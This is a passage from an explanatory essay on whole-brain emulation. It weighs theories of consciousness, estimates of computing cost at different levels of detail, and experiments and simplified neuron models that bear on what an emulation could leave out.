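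People who welcome biological naturalism also disagree about which part of life matters. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, a commentary on Seth's paper, calls Seth's reliance on predictive processing "probably a wrong turn". In another commentary, *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Johannes Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. If Kleiner is right, engineers might be able to build the property that matters into a machine. A third response, *Diverse Intelligence*, goes further, arguing that we are very unlikely to find convincing limits on what can be conscious, because very simple systems have surprising abilities and hybrids of living and engineered material already exist. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel similarly complains in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate"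 for Consciousness?* that it isn't always clear which property animals have that computers lack, or why it should matter.

Godfrey-Smith had already given a different argument in 2016, which Seth summarises: replacing living parts of the brain with non-living ones will inevitably change both how it works inside and how the person behaves. This is partly because metabolism limits what neurons can do, and partly because of electromagnetic fields and the exact timing of signals. Chalmers's thought experiment assumes that only the material changes. If that never happens in practice, the thought experiment gives us no reason to think that experience would survive.

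The objection that metabolism matters is a serious one to the thought experiment, but the builder of an emulation can check part of it. If metabolism matters because it changes when neurons fire, a model without it will show the wrong activity, and she can add it. She can't detect the problem only if metabolism matters to experience apart from its effects on what the brain does, and nobody has evidence for that. Everything we know to be conscious is alive, but it also has a nervous system that evolved on Earth, so we can't tell from this which of those facts is essential.

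### Mandelbaum's dilemma

In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum asks whether copying someone's connectome would reproduce her personality, intelligence and experience. He says the answer depends on the theory of consciousness. On two of the three theories he considers, the copy could be conscious. One holds that a mental state is conscious when you have a thought about it, and the other that it is conscious when many parts of the mind can use it. Both describe functions that something other than a neuron could perform. On the third, the biological view, which he associates with the philosopher Ned Block, consciousness needs our particular biological machinery.

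Block's main evidence comes from an experiment in which people briefly see twelve letters in three rows of four. Without a cue, they can report only three or four letters in total. But if a cue afterwards picks out one row, they can report three or four letters from that row, whichever row it is. They seem to see all twelve letters but have access to only a few, which is a problem for theories that identify consciousness with being available for report.

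But this is no reason to think that an emulation would lack experience. If people experience the unreported letters, something in the visual system is presumably responsible, and a detailed emulation would copy that activity too. The experiment counts against some functionalist theories, but copying the whole brain was supposed to let us avoid choosing between those. Mandelbaum himself claims only that the biological theory is still a serious possibility, not that it is true.

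His other argument is about neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin, which a connectome leaves out. Drugs can put you to sleep, calm you down or make you hallucinate, probably without changing any of your wiring. So functionalists have to accept that the important operations happen below the level of whole neurons, perhaps far below it. He concludes that we must choose between this "subneural functionalism" and the biological theory, and that either choice is bad for uploading.

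Subneural functionalism and the biological theory pose very different problems for emulation. Subneural functionalism means the copy needs more computing power, but Sandberg and Bostrom never proposed to run a bare connectome, and their level 6 already includes neurotransmitters. The computing power needed becomes unattainable only if the important operations happen at the level of single molecules. If the biological theory is true, no amount of computing power would make the copy conscious.

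Mandelbaum also thinks that an unconscious copy might be useless even to people who only want its intelligence. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so uploads without feelings might have no motives and do nothing, and perhaps they wouldn't have beliefs either. This argument works against a copy that leaves out the mechanisms of motivation, but not against one that reproduces everything behind the original's behaviour. That copy would still act as the original would, whether or not we called what drives it a desire.

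### Spending the money on hardware

On IIT or the stronger biological views, a builder who wanted a conscious copy would need a different kind of machine, or living tissue, rather than a more detailed simulation. Going from spiking neurons to single molecules would multiply the computing power required by 10²⁵ without changing whether the copy feels anything. Even a simulation of every particle, which Sandberg and Bostrom suggest would plausibly be enough, would fail on these views because it would still be a program on a conventional computer.

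Neuromorphic hardware is the obvious candidate for a machine that would be conscious under IIT. Like the nervous system, it has many small circuits that work at once, often send each other spikes, and keep their memory close by rather than in a central store. Some designs also use continuous voltages instead of ones and zeros. *The Problem with Phi* (Cerullo, 2015), a critique of IIT, reports that Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch have claimed that such a device would be conscious if its connections and activity were similar enough to a brain's, while an emulation on a conventional computer would not. Schwitzgebel notes in *AI and Consciousness* that under IIT, engineers could straightforwardly design systems with as much consciousness as they liked.

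It is much less clear whether real neuromorphic chips would qualify. Marshall and colleagues proposed to find out by programming a model of one to imitate a small target system, as they had with the 117-unit computer. They expected the model to have hardly any causal structure, a rich structure unrelated to the target's, or a rich structure that matched it. Only the last would be useful for uploading, because the second might give the copy experiences unrelated to the person's. The calculation is also harder than it was for the ordinary computer, because the bottlenecks that made that computer fail also made it easy to analyse.

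You can't tell much about whether a chip would be conscious under IIT from the label "neuromorphic." In Intel's Loihi chips, one digital core updates thousands of model neurons in turn, so those neurons share circuits much as the registers did in the small computer. A chip with a separate physical circuit for every neuron and synapse would be more likely to be conscious under IIT, but emulating a human brain this way would take about 170 trillion synapse circuits, wired to match one person's.

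For biological naturalists, the answer depends on what they think life contributes to consciousness. Seth accepts that suitable hardware might provide it if it is continuous electrical activity or precise timing. If it is metabolism, a neuromorphic chip lacks it just as a laptop does, and the copy would need living neurons. Laboratories can already connect cultured neurons to computers, but nobody can grow a brain with a chosen person's synapses. Mandelbaum remarks that putting someone's wiring into hardware just like ours would be cloning a brain rather than emulating it.

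An upload on hardware like this could also lose some of its main attractions. You can back up a program or move it to a new machine because it doesn't depend on the details of any one chip. Seth describes how the researcher Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to configure chips for various tasks, and found that some of the configurations worked only because of where the components sat in relation to the power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, so he tried evolving them in fridges set to different temperatures. A mind that relied on its hardware in this way might be conscious, but you couldn't count on restoring it from a backup.

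Brute-force emulation lets a builder avoid choosing between functionalist theories of consciousness, but she still has to assume that functionalism is true. She makes that assumption when she chooses a conventional computer, before any scanning begins, and she can't learn whether it was correct from anything the finished copy does or says.

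## What could be left out if we knew which operations produce consciousness?

Suppose functionalism is true, so that a computer copy of a brain could be conscious, and neuroscientists gave a builder a reliable list of the brain operations that produce experience. She could then leave out everything else, including any levels of detail she had added only as a precaution. The savings would depend on which resources she wants to conserve and what sort of mind she wants to build.

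### The critical level

Chandaria and colleagues define the critical level as the coarsest description of a system that still keeps everything its consciousness depends on. Two systems that match at this level have the same experience even if their finer details differ, but systems that match only at a coarser level might not. The idea is a simplification because a theory can have requirements at several levels, in which case Chandaria and colleagues count the finest one as critical.

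They sort theories by which level is critical in each. Their five levels are different kinds of facts about a system, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom's eleven levels differ mostly in the size of the parts they describe.

| Level of description | What it keeps | A view on which it is critical |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Inputs and outputs | Behaviourism: anything that acts conscious is conscious |
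| Computational | The steps that turn inputs into outputs | Global workspace theory and most other functionalist theories |
| Intrinsic causal structure | How the physical parts constrain one another | Integrated information theory |
| Organismic | How the system keeps itself alive | Seth's biological naturalism |
| Organism and environment | How an animal and its surroundings act on each other | Enactivism, which locates experience in that interaction |

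Chandaria and colleagues include a level only if a serious theory requires it and the next coarser level can't express the properties that matter under that theory. They list five levels, but a new theory could add a sixth.

An emulation on an ordinary computer is more likely to be conscious if the computational level is critical, because a program can reproduce steps of processing. But knowing that this level is critical wouldn't tell the builder how finely to model the brain. Consciousness might depend only on which neurons fire and when, while the firing depends on chemistry inside the cells. The builder would then have to simulate the chemistry or find a rule that takes less computation and has the same effect on firing.

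### What four theories would let a builder drop

According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes, such as those for vision, memory and language, work unconsciously and compete for access to a shared workspace with limited capacity. Information that gains access is broadcast to all the other processes, and that broadcast makes it conscious. If so, an emulator would have to keep the competition, the workspace's limited capacity and the broadcast. It could replace the inner workings of each specialised process with anything that gave the same results, such as ordinary image-recognition software in place of the early visual system.

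Recurrent processing theory places experience in the sensory processing that a builder guided by global workspace theory would simplify to save money. When you look at something, signals first pass from lower to higher visual areas, and on this theory you don't experience anything yet. Experience starts when the higher areas send signals back, forming loops that bind colour, shape and motion together. A builder who accepted this theory could leave out the workspace, and with it much of planning and language, but she would have to keep the loops. She would also need to know which loops matter, because feedback occurs throughout the brain, including in circuits that seem to have nothing to do with consciousness.

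According to higher-order thought theory, seeing a red apple is conscious only if you also represent yourself as seeing it. The emulator would need the perception and a mechanism that monitors it, but it could produce the perception in any way. Attention schema theory probably requires the least. It holds that the brain uses a rough model of its own attention to control it, just as it uses a rough model of the body to move it, and that we call the model of attention awareness. The emulator would need a way of directing attention and a simplified model of it. However, supporters think the raw feeling is an illusion that the model creates, so a builder who thinks the feeling is real would have little reason to rely on this theory.

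A builder can't combine these savings. If she isn't sure which theory is right, she has to keep everything required by any theory she takes seriously. The theories may also describe parts of one process. Chandaria and colleagues sketch a version in which feedback loops build a model of the world, the contents of that model compete for the workspace, and the system models itself doing all this. If that is right, she would have to keep all of these mechanisms even with a complete theory.

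The choice of hardware may also matter, because you can read several of these theories as claims about physical parts, as Chandaria and colleagues point out. Feedback would then mean neurons or circuits that constrain each other at the same moment, so a processor that works through the same loops one step at a time wouldn't have it.

### Leaving out the cerebellum

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Some people are born without one and are plainly conscious, though they may learn to walk and talk late and with difficulty. So it seems that an emulation could leave out the cerebellum, and with it 80% of the neurons, and still be conscious.

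People born without a cerebellum do have problems with both movement and thinking, though. *Small but Mighty*, a review of myths about the cerebellum, reports both in every well-studied case, including slurred speech, delayed language and poor results at school. The evidence is also thin. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants*, a report on one such patient, notes that small pieces of cerebellum usually remain and that high mortality leaves few living people to study. These patients' brains also developed without a cerebellum, so deleting it from a copy of an adult brain that had always relied on one could do more damage.

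The saving in computing power is also much smaller than 80%, because the running cost mostly follows the number of synapses. Textbook figures allow a rough count:

- Nearly all of the cerebellum's neurons are granule cells, which are tiny and have about four main inputs each. That makes roughly 0.3 trillion synapses.
- The granule cells mostly send signals to Purkinje cells. There are 15 to 30 million of these, with up to 200,000 inputs each, which makes 3 to 6 trillion synapses.

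Together these are 2 to 4% of the brain's 170 trillion synapses. In the earlier five-compartment model, leaving out the cerebellum would save around 5% of the arithmetic, with about 2% coming from neurons and another 2 to 4% from synapses. The count omits some less numerous cell types, but even if the true number of synapses were twice as high, the saving would be under 10%.

An event-driven simulation would change this, because it does most of its arithmetic on neurons rather than synapses. Leaving out the cerebellum could then save up to 80% of the arithmetic. The saving would probably be smaller, since a modeller wouldn't need five compartments for the cerebellum's small cells.

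Larger savings would require leaving out regions whose role is disputed. Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness*, reports on two neuroscientists who place raw consciousness in the brainstem, partly because stimulating the cortex can make people see light or hear sounds but almost never causes pain. If they are right, a builder who only wanted the emulation to feel something might be able to leave out most of the cortex, and with it most of the synapses. She would be removing the part that mattered most, however, if they are wrong.

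### Leaving out detail

Simulating the brain in less detail saves far more than leaving out regions. By Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, a builder who learned that she needed only level 4 detail, not level 6, could cut the computing power required from 10²⁵ FLOP/s to 10¹⁸ or 10¹⁹.

Sandberg and Bostrom also mention that an emulation could use different levels of detail in different parts of the brain. This sounds like a good way to use a theory of consciousness: model the important circuits finely and everything else coarsely. But the fine part quickly dominates the cost. If a fraction *p* of the brain needs level 6 and the rest needs only level 4, the total is

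*p* × 10²⁵ + (1 − *p*) × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

If *p* is 1%, this comes to about 10²³ FLOP/s, which is 100 times less than modelling everything at level 6 but still 100,000 times more than level 4. The part modelled at level 6 would need as little compute as the rest only if it were one ten-millionth of the brain, or a few thousand neurons. So learning *where* consciousness happens would save much less compute than learning that it doesn't depend on fine detail anywhere.

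### Which costs would fall

Running the model is only one of the four costs of an emulation, and the other three respond quite differently to these two savings.

| Cost | Leave out the cerebellum | Use level 4 instead of level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | About 5% less, or up to 80% less if event-driven | One to ten million times less |
| Scanning the brain | About 10% less, in line with its volume | Same basic images, fewer chemical stains |
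| Measuring component rules | Slightly fewer types of cell | No rules for metabolites, but still rules for learning |
| Fitting the settings | Fewer neurons to record and fit | Much cheaper trial runs, but still the same recordings |

The basic images cost the same for levels 4, 5 and 6. A builder who drops to level 4 could leave out the stains that show metabolites. If she had planned on 30 stains, this might cut the imaging bill by a large factor, though she would probably still need a few stains to tell working synapses from silent ones.

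Level 4 likewise needs only some of the component rules. It can leave out equations for the chemistry inside a cell, but a copy that learns still needs rules for how synapses change over hours and days, and those were the expensive ones to measure. Fitting the model would be cheaper to the extent that it consists of repeated runs, but the recordings of living brains used for fitting would cost as much as before.

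At level 6, the hardware alone would cost over $3 quadrillion at the price of today's largest supercomputers, and the scan would be a tiny share of the total. At level 4, one supercomputer costing about $600 million might be enough, while imaging a whole human brain with today's electron microscopes would cost $40 billion to $800 billion. Nearly all of the remaining cost would therefore be for the scan, and knowing more about consciousness would do little to reduce that.

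### Some mind, a human mind, or this person

So far the builder has cared only about consciousness. Most people interested in uploading also want the copy to be a particular person, with that person's memories and character. Memories and character might depend on finer or coarser details than consciousness does.

Using Sandberg and Bostrom's numbering, let *C* be the level of detail that consciousness requires, *B* the level that normal human thought and behaviour require, and *M* the level at which the model must run to keep one person's memories and personality. The copy has to satisfy whichever requirement is finest:

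- some conscious mind: level *C*
- a human-like mind: the larger of *C* and *B*
- this person: the largest of *C*, *B* and *M*

Suppose *B* is 5 and *M* is 4, but the builder doesn't know *C* and models the brain at level 7 to be safe, which needs 10²⁶ FLOP/s. If she then learns that *C* is no more than 5, she can drop to level 5, which needs 10²² FLOP/s, cutting the computation by a factor of 10,000. But if the larger of *B* and *M* is 6, she can only drop to level 6, and the same discovery cuts the computation by a factor of ten. If the larger is 7, the discovery saves nothing.

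Someone who wants only a conscious mind could leave out the most, because she needn't copy a brain at all. On global workspace theory, for example, she could skip the scan and write software with a workspace. Chandaria and colleagues report that AI researchers have found something like a workspace in language models, a small set of internal representations that has limited capacity and that many later processing steps can use. Other researchers prefer to call it working memory, and Chandaria and colleagues say that the finding isn't evidence for or against phenomenal consciousness. But if the theory were true and this counted as a workspace, a conscious mind might need no more resources than a chatbot.

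A human-like mind requires more, because it has to talk, move and learn as people do. The builder would have to keep the cerebellum or replace it with something that does the same job. But she could combine data from many brains and generate many of the synapses by a general rule instead of measuring each one.

To emulate a particular person, a builder has to measure the details that store that person's memories. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists in 2024, and 70.5% of those who answered the question agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths rather than in molecular details. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, 17 of 21 people who work on preserving bodies and brains for future revival also agreed with this, though they have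 a reason to hope it is true.

If the majority is right, a person's memories are spread over an enormous number of synapses, and we couldn't use a theory of consciousness to decide which ones to ignore. Most of your memories aren't conscious at any given moment. You can go for years without thinking of a song and then sing it. An emulator that kept only the operations producing your present experience would lose the song.

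Surgery gives further evidence that memory and consciousness depend on different things. In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, surgeons cool the patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and experience stops with it. Patients wake up with their long-term memories and personalities largely intact, which *Structural brain preservation* takes as evidence that both are in the brain's structure rather than its ongoing activity. Worms that learned something before being frozen also remembered it after revival, although *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* reports that nobody has independently replicated this experiment. So even a complete account of the activity that produces experience might not explain much about how the brain stores memories when that activity is absent.

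Neuroscientists also disagree about how fine the details that store memories are. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked which features someone would have to measure to read a memory from a motionless brain. Most respondents thought the atomic details of molecules could be ignored, but most also thought the types and locations of at least some individual molecules would be needed, which is much finer detail than a wiring diagram gives. One reason to doubt that a wiring diagram is enough is that the small spines on which many synapses sit can disappear when hippocampal tissue gets cold and come back in the same places when it warms up, so something else must record where they belong.

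Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the other neuroscientists whom the team contacted replied to the survey, and some who agreed that memories are in the synapses added that this was "wild speculation". Still, the answers show that a builder can't assume a wiring diagram is enough. At the 2007 workshop, John Fiala thought that capturing what is specific to one brain would take at least level 4, and others thought it would take at least level 5.

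This problem can be partly avoided because the model doesn't have to run at the level of detail at which the scanner measures. If a synapse's strength depends on how many receptors it has, the scanner must count the receptors, but the model might need only one number for the strength. Fine-grained memory would then make scanning harder without adding much to the computation needed to run the model. This works only if that number is also enough to predict how the synapse will change later, which it may not be, as the earlier example of receptor numbers and strengths showed.

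### When the answer costs more

All of these savings assume that the critical level is no finer than the one the builder chose, but it could be finer. If the builder at level 7 learned that consciousness required level 9, where the model tracks how protein complexes are distributed inside each cell, she would need 10³⁰ FLOP/s instead of 10²⁶. That is 10,000 times more, the same factor she saved in the optimistic example.

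Emulation would be even harder if consciousness depended on quantum effects. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff think it involves such effects in microtubules, tiny tubes inside neurons. Chandaria and colleagues explain that an ordinary computer needs exponentially more computing power to simulate a quantum system as the number of particles grows. If each particle has two possible states, describing *n* of them together can take 2ⁿ numbers, which is about 10¹⁵ for 50 particles and 10³⁰ for 100. No plausible supercomputer could simulate a brain this way. Penrose also thinks the relevant physics can't be computed at all.

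Most scientists don't expect this to happen. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that such quantum states in the brain would last at most 10⁻¹³ seconds, while neural activity takes a thousandth to a tenth of a second. Supporters of the quantum theory dispute his calculation and cite experiments that report quantum effects in microtubules at room temperature, but those results are also contested.

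If a theory of consciousness required a body, simulating one might add surprisingly little computation. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating the muscles and movements of a human body would take around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and a convincing environment for all the senses several times that. Together these are less than a thousandth of the computing power needed for a level 4 brain. But the simulated body in this estimate has no metabolism. If consciousness required simulated cells that kept themselves alive, the builder would have to model chemistry throughout the body, which could easily take more computing power than the brain.

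Knowing which operations produce consciousness would be useful even if it made emulation more expensive, because without that knowledge a builder might pay for a copy that felt nothing. If she has to guess, including too much detail is safer than including too little. As Chandaria and colleagues point out, a system with the right fine-grained organisation probably has the right coarse-grained organisation as well, but the reverse is much less likely.

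### Have experiments narrowed it down?

*A theory of neural emulators* (2024) argues that physics allows a complete emulation of the brain, including its conscious states, but says nobody knows at what level of emulation consciousness appears. *Biostasis*, a research roadmap, calls the level "a subject of much debate". The Cogitate experiment, described in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), is the most ambitious attempt to settle part of the debate.

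Before neutral teams ran the experiment, supporters of the two theories agreed on its design and on what would count as failure. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like symbols. Each picture faced left, right or forwards and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants had to spot a few particular targets, so only some of the pictures mattered to the task. The teams measured brain activity with fMRI in 120 people, with magnetic sensors outside the head in 102, and with electrodes already inside the skull in 34 epilepsy patients.

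The theories made three pairs of competing predictions:

- **Location.** Workspace theory predicted that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, would carry information about what people saw. Integrated information theory predicted that the back of the brain would carry it and the front would add nothing.
- **Timing.** Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. Integrated information theory predicted activity at the back for as long as the picture lasted.
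- **Connections.** Workspace theory predicted a brief synchronisation between the prefrontal cortex and the areas that respond to faces or objects. Integrated information theory predicted a lasting synchronisation within the back of the brain.

Electrode recordings from the back of the brain distinguished faces from objects with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 70% for the front and 50% for guessing. Only the recordings from the back revealed which way a face was pointing, and adding data from the front never improved the results from the back. These findings on location fit integrated information theory well but are harder for workspace theory to explain, because the participants could clearly see which way the faces were pointing.

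The timing results were worse for workspace theory. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, none showed the predicted pair of bursts, though many responded when a picture appeared, so they were sensitive enough to detect a response. At the back of the brain, 25 of 657 electrodes stayed active for as long as the picture was shown. That was enough to pass the test, but it suggests that only a small part of the region behaves this way. Information about which way a face pointed faded after half a second, even when the face stayed on the screen longer.

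Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchronisation at the back of the brain, but the teams found only brief synchronisation there. This negative result is less secure than it looks, because only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The planned analysis also found none of the predicted synchronisation with the prefrontal cortex, though a second, exploratory analysis found some at about the right time.

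People disagree about how to interpret the results. The neutral researchers declined to pick a winner. Their paper includes each camp's interpretation and invites readers to weigh the evidence themselves. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* concludes that neither theory's central prediction fully held up, and adds that supporters of workspace theory have published their own interpretation. A sceptic could also object that everyone saw every picture clearly, so the experiment may have tracked how the brain processes pictures rather than what makes seeing them conscious. Ferrante and colleagues reply that they were trying to refute two theories, not to find the basis of consciousness, and that a failed prediction is harder to excuse when the picture is clearly visible.

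A more basic problem for someone building an emulation is that the experiment didn't record single neurons, let alone the chemistry inside them. It compared regions and timings because, as Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge, the computational core of either theory is difficult to test directly. Even if one theory had clearly won, a builder would have learned which regions to keep but not whether to model them at level 4 or level 6, and the big savings come from reducing the level of detail.

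Animal experiments can get closer to that question, because researchers can record from individual neurons. In February 2026, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues published *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, a plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice. Such recordings could show whether the predicted patterns exist among individual cells, but not whether a model that left out the cells' chemistry would feel anything.

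Several researchers doubt that current theories will identify which operations produce consciousness. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, call the biophysical basis of consciousness a substantial challenge for this century. The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026) describes the field as at an impasse and attributes this to the assumption that waking life is a stream of conscious representations. In October 2026 Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, a past president and the president-elect of the field's main scientific association, published a paper asking whether grand theories of consciousness have been useful. Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, reports that they concluded the theories have not been useful.

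## How do abstract and targeted models work, and what do they lose?

A games-console emulator doesn't have to reproduce every step of the original software. If an old program uses an operating system routine to calculate a square root, the emulator can skip the routine and have the new machine's processor calculate the answer faster. This works because we know what a square root is. Sandberg and Bostrom contrast this shortcut with an analogue video effect, which an emulator might get right only by simulating the electronics in detail.

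A targeted model of the brain reproduces only the operations that matter for a chosen result, such as detecting motion or being conscious, using whatever method needs the least computation. Nobody has a reliable list of the operations behind consciousness, but researchers have been building simplified models of neurons and circuits for decades, and some have measured what they gained and lost by simplifying.

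### Moravec and the retina

In the 1990s the roboticist Hans Moravec used this idea to estimate how much computing power would match a human brain. He started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists knew roughly what it does and engineers had already written robot vision programs that do something similar. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasons as follows:

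1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each signals edges or movement in its own patch of the image, about ten times a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

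One modern GPU can do more than that. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a brain of spiking neurons, which is ten thousand times the earlier figure, and 10²² for one with detailed electrophysiology, which is a hundred million times it. An instruction isn't quite the same as a FLOP, but the difference is tiny compared with these gaps.

The gaps are so large because Moravec estimated the computation needed by efficient programs that do the combined job of a thousand neurons without representing any of them. Dividing his 10¹⁴ instructions a second among 100 billion neurons gives each neuron 1,000 a second. Moravec himself says this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed spikes in a second. The roadmap's level 4 model uses about ten million operations a second for each neuron.

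Moravec's last step, scaling up from the retina to the brain by size, is the weakest. By his own figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neurons would have multiplied the retina's figure by only 1,000, giving 10¹² instructions a second. He checks his estimate against Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of the power he estimates for a brain, and he finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But he gives no independent reason for that fraction, so the check adds very little support for his estimate.

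In his 2020 report on brain computation for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, Joseph Carlsmith gives estimates of this kind less weight than one based on the mechanisms in and between cells. He isn't sure how much computing it would take to reproduce everything the retina does, or how similar the retina is to the rest of the brain, and he notes that some newer models of retinal neurons point to higher numbers. His preferred estimate is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a range that includes Moravec's figure. However, both estimated the computing power needed to do what a brain can do, and copying a particular brain could take much more.

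Uploading someone by Moravec's method would require a description of what each piece of tissue computes, and nobody has one for most of the cortex. That would be an obstacle well before the cost of the hardware. Moravec also doesn't save memory the way he saves computation. He allows one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes in all. The contents of those bytes would differ from person to person, even if everyone could use the same program for detecting edges.

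### Simplifying one neuron

A more cautious approach is to keep every neuron and try to simulate it with less computation. Simulating the dendrites, the branches that receive signals, takes most of the computation in a detailed neuron model. A signal weakens as it travels along a branch to the cell body, so its effect depends on where on the branch it arrived.

*An efficient analytical reduction of detailed nonlinear neuron models* (Amsalem, Eyal and colleagues, 2020) describes Neuron_Reduce, a method that replaces each main dendrite and all its branches with a single cylinder. The method sets the cylinder's length and width so that it passes signals to the cell body as the original tree did. It then moves each synapse to the point on the cylinder from which its signal reaches the cell body at the same strength as before, and synapses that land on the same point are computed together. In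 a model of a large neuron from a rat's cortex, this cut the number of compartments from 642 to 50. With 10,000 synapses, simulating 50 seconds of activity took 69 seconds of computing instead of 2,906. Across different cells and numbers of synapses, simulations ran 40 to 250 times faster.

The simplified neuron fired 11.3 times a second on average, compared with 11.8 for the detailed one. Spike timing matched less well, scoring 0.8 on a scale where 1 means that every spike in one model has a matching spike in the other. When the input came from a simulated piece of cortex, the score was 0.71.

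The match was poor when the neuron had NMDA receptors and fired slowly, and improved a lot above about seven spikes a second. NMDA receptors let in more current when the membrane around them is already excited, so synapses close together on a branch can amplify each other. Merging the branches changes which synapses are close together, which probably explains the errors. Real cortical neurons have NMDA receptors and typically fire only a few times a second, so the simplified neuron is least accurate under the conditions in which an emulation would mostly use it. *The Neural Analysis Toolkit Unifies Semi-Analytical Techniques to Simplify, Understand, and Simulate Dendrites* describes a newer method that also preserves how different points on a dendrite affect each other and can track ion concentrations.

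### Imitating a neuron with a neural network

Another way to simplify a neuron is to ignore its anatomy and train an artificial neural network to produce the same spikes. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) includes 2021 work that did this for a detailed model of one large cortical neuron. The network needed five to eight layers. When Beniaguev's team removed the NMDA receptors from the model neuron, a network with one hidden layer was enough, so most of the extra depth came from one type of receptor. The preprint of the 2021 work, *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, reports a speed-up of about 2,000 times.

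The number of layers needed to imitate a neuron depends heavily on the kind of network, so it isn't a reliable measure of how complicated the neuron is. Beniaguev's network had about ten million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) designed a network that works more like a neuron, with internal quantities that build up and fade at different speeds. It reached the same accuracy with 53,000 parameters, and a version that first adds up neighbouring inputs, as a dendrite does, needed only 8,000.

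These differences would matter a great deal in a whole brain. Suppose every one of 86 billion neurons needed a network like this, and each parameter took one multiplication and one addition per millisecond:

| Network imitating the neuron | Parameters | FLOP/s for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Beniaguev's network | 10,000,000 | 1.7 × 10²¹ |
| Standard recurrent network (LSTM) | 266,000 | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |
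| Spieler's network | 53,000 | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Spieler's network with branches | 8,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |

The last figure is close to the roadmap's estimate for level 4, although the network imitates a level 5 model of a neuron. The figure is very rough, because most of the brain's neurons are far smaller than this one and a large human neuron can have many more than the 1,278 inputs in the test. But it suggests that some of the computation at level 5 comes from how modellers write down the physics, and that a builder could avoid that computation without losing much.

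Spieler's team needed between 10 and 20 of the fading internal quantities to make accurate predictions, whereas a basic point neuron has only one or two. Removing the hidden layer that combines the inputs also made the results much worse. So for this type of cell, the simplest point neuron probably leaves out something that affects when the cell fires.

The accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds. The target score of 0.991 means that if you pick one millisecond when the neuron fired and one when it didn't, the network gives the first a higher chance of a spike 99.1% of the time. But a neuron that fires once a second is silent for the other 999 milliseconds, and on average the network would give about nine of those a higher chance of a spike than the millisecond when the neuron fired. These errors may hardly matter if they all fall within a few milliseconds of the real spike, but otherwise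 they could spread through a circuit.

These networks were all trained on a computer model of a neuron, so they lack whatever that model leaves out, including the slow changes involved in learning. They were also trained on only one neuron, with one shape. A builder would need either a new network for each of a person's neurons or a reliable way to choose the 8,000 numbers from a scan. Training each new network requires examples from a detailed model of its neuron, so she would first have to build that model, which needs more computation, and run it for a while.

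But the networks could save money on fitting. Beniaguev points out that you can calculate how a small change to any input would change a network's output. Modellers could use this to decide which way to adjust a circuit's settings, with much less trial and error.

Beniaguev also gives a reason to expect that simplification will often work. He guesses that evolution may favour separable parts because it can improve each one without breaking the others. He compares this to engineering, where tailoring a program to the quirks of one chip improves performance but means starting again when the next chip comes out, so over time engineers who do this lose to those who keep program and chip separate. His best example in the brain is the spike, since a neuron sends either a spike or nothing down its axon at any moment, however complicated its internal chemistry. EuanMcLean takes the opposite view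 and thinks evolution had no reason to keep the brain's levels separate, since tangled designs save energy. Beniaguev calls his own ideas loosely grounded intuitions, and they don't cover signals that bypass spikes, like the worm's neuropeptides.

### Simplifying a circuit

Small errors in modelling each neuron might cancel out across a circuit, or they might grow. To find out, a modeller needs two versions of the same circuit that differ only in how detailed the neurons are. *Systematic Integration of Structural and Functional Data into Multi-scale Models of Mouse Primary Visual Cortex* (Billeh et al., 2020) describes such a pair. Both versions have about 230,000 neurons, with the same positions and connections. The simple version models every neuron as a point. The detailed version does this only for an outer ring of neurons, and divides each of the roughly 50,000 neurons in the middle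 into many compartments.

*Brain Modeling ToolKit*, which describes the software, reports that simulating one second of activity took slightly over an hour on 384 processor cores for the detailed version and about three minutes on a single core for the simple version. The detailed version therefore used about 7,700 times as much processor time. The difference between a detailed neuron and a point neuron is probably greater, since most of the neurons in the detailed version were already point neurons. If nearly all the time went on the 50,000 detailed neurons, each took about 35,000 times as much processor time as a point neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom guessed in 2008 that level 5 would need 10,000 times as much computation as level 4, which fits these measurements well.

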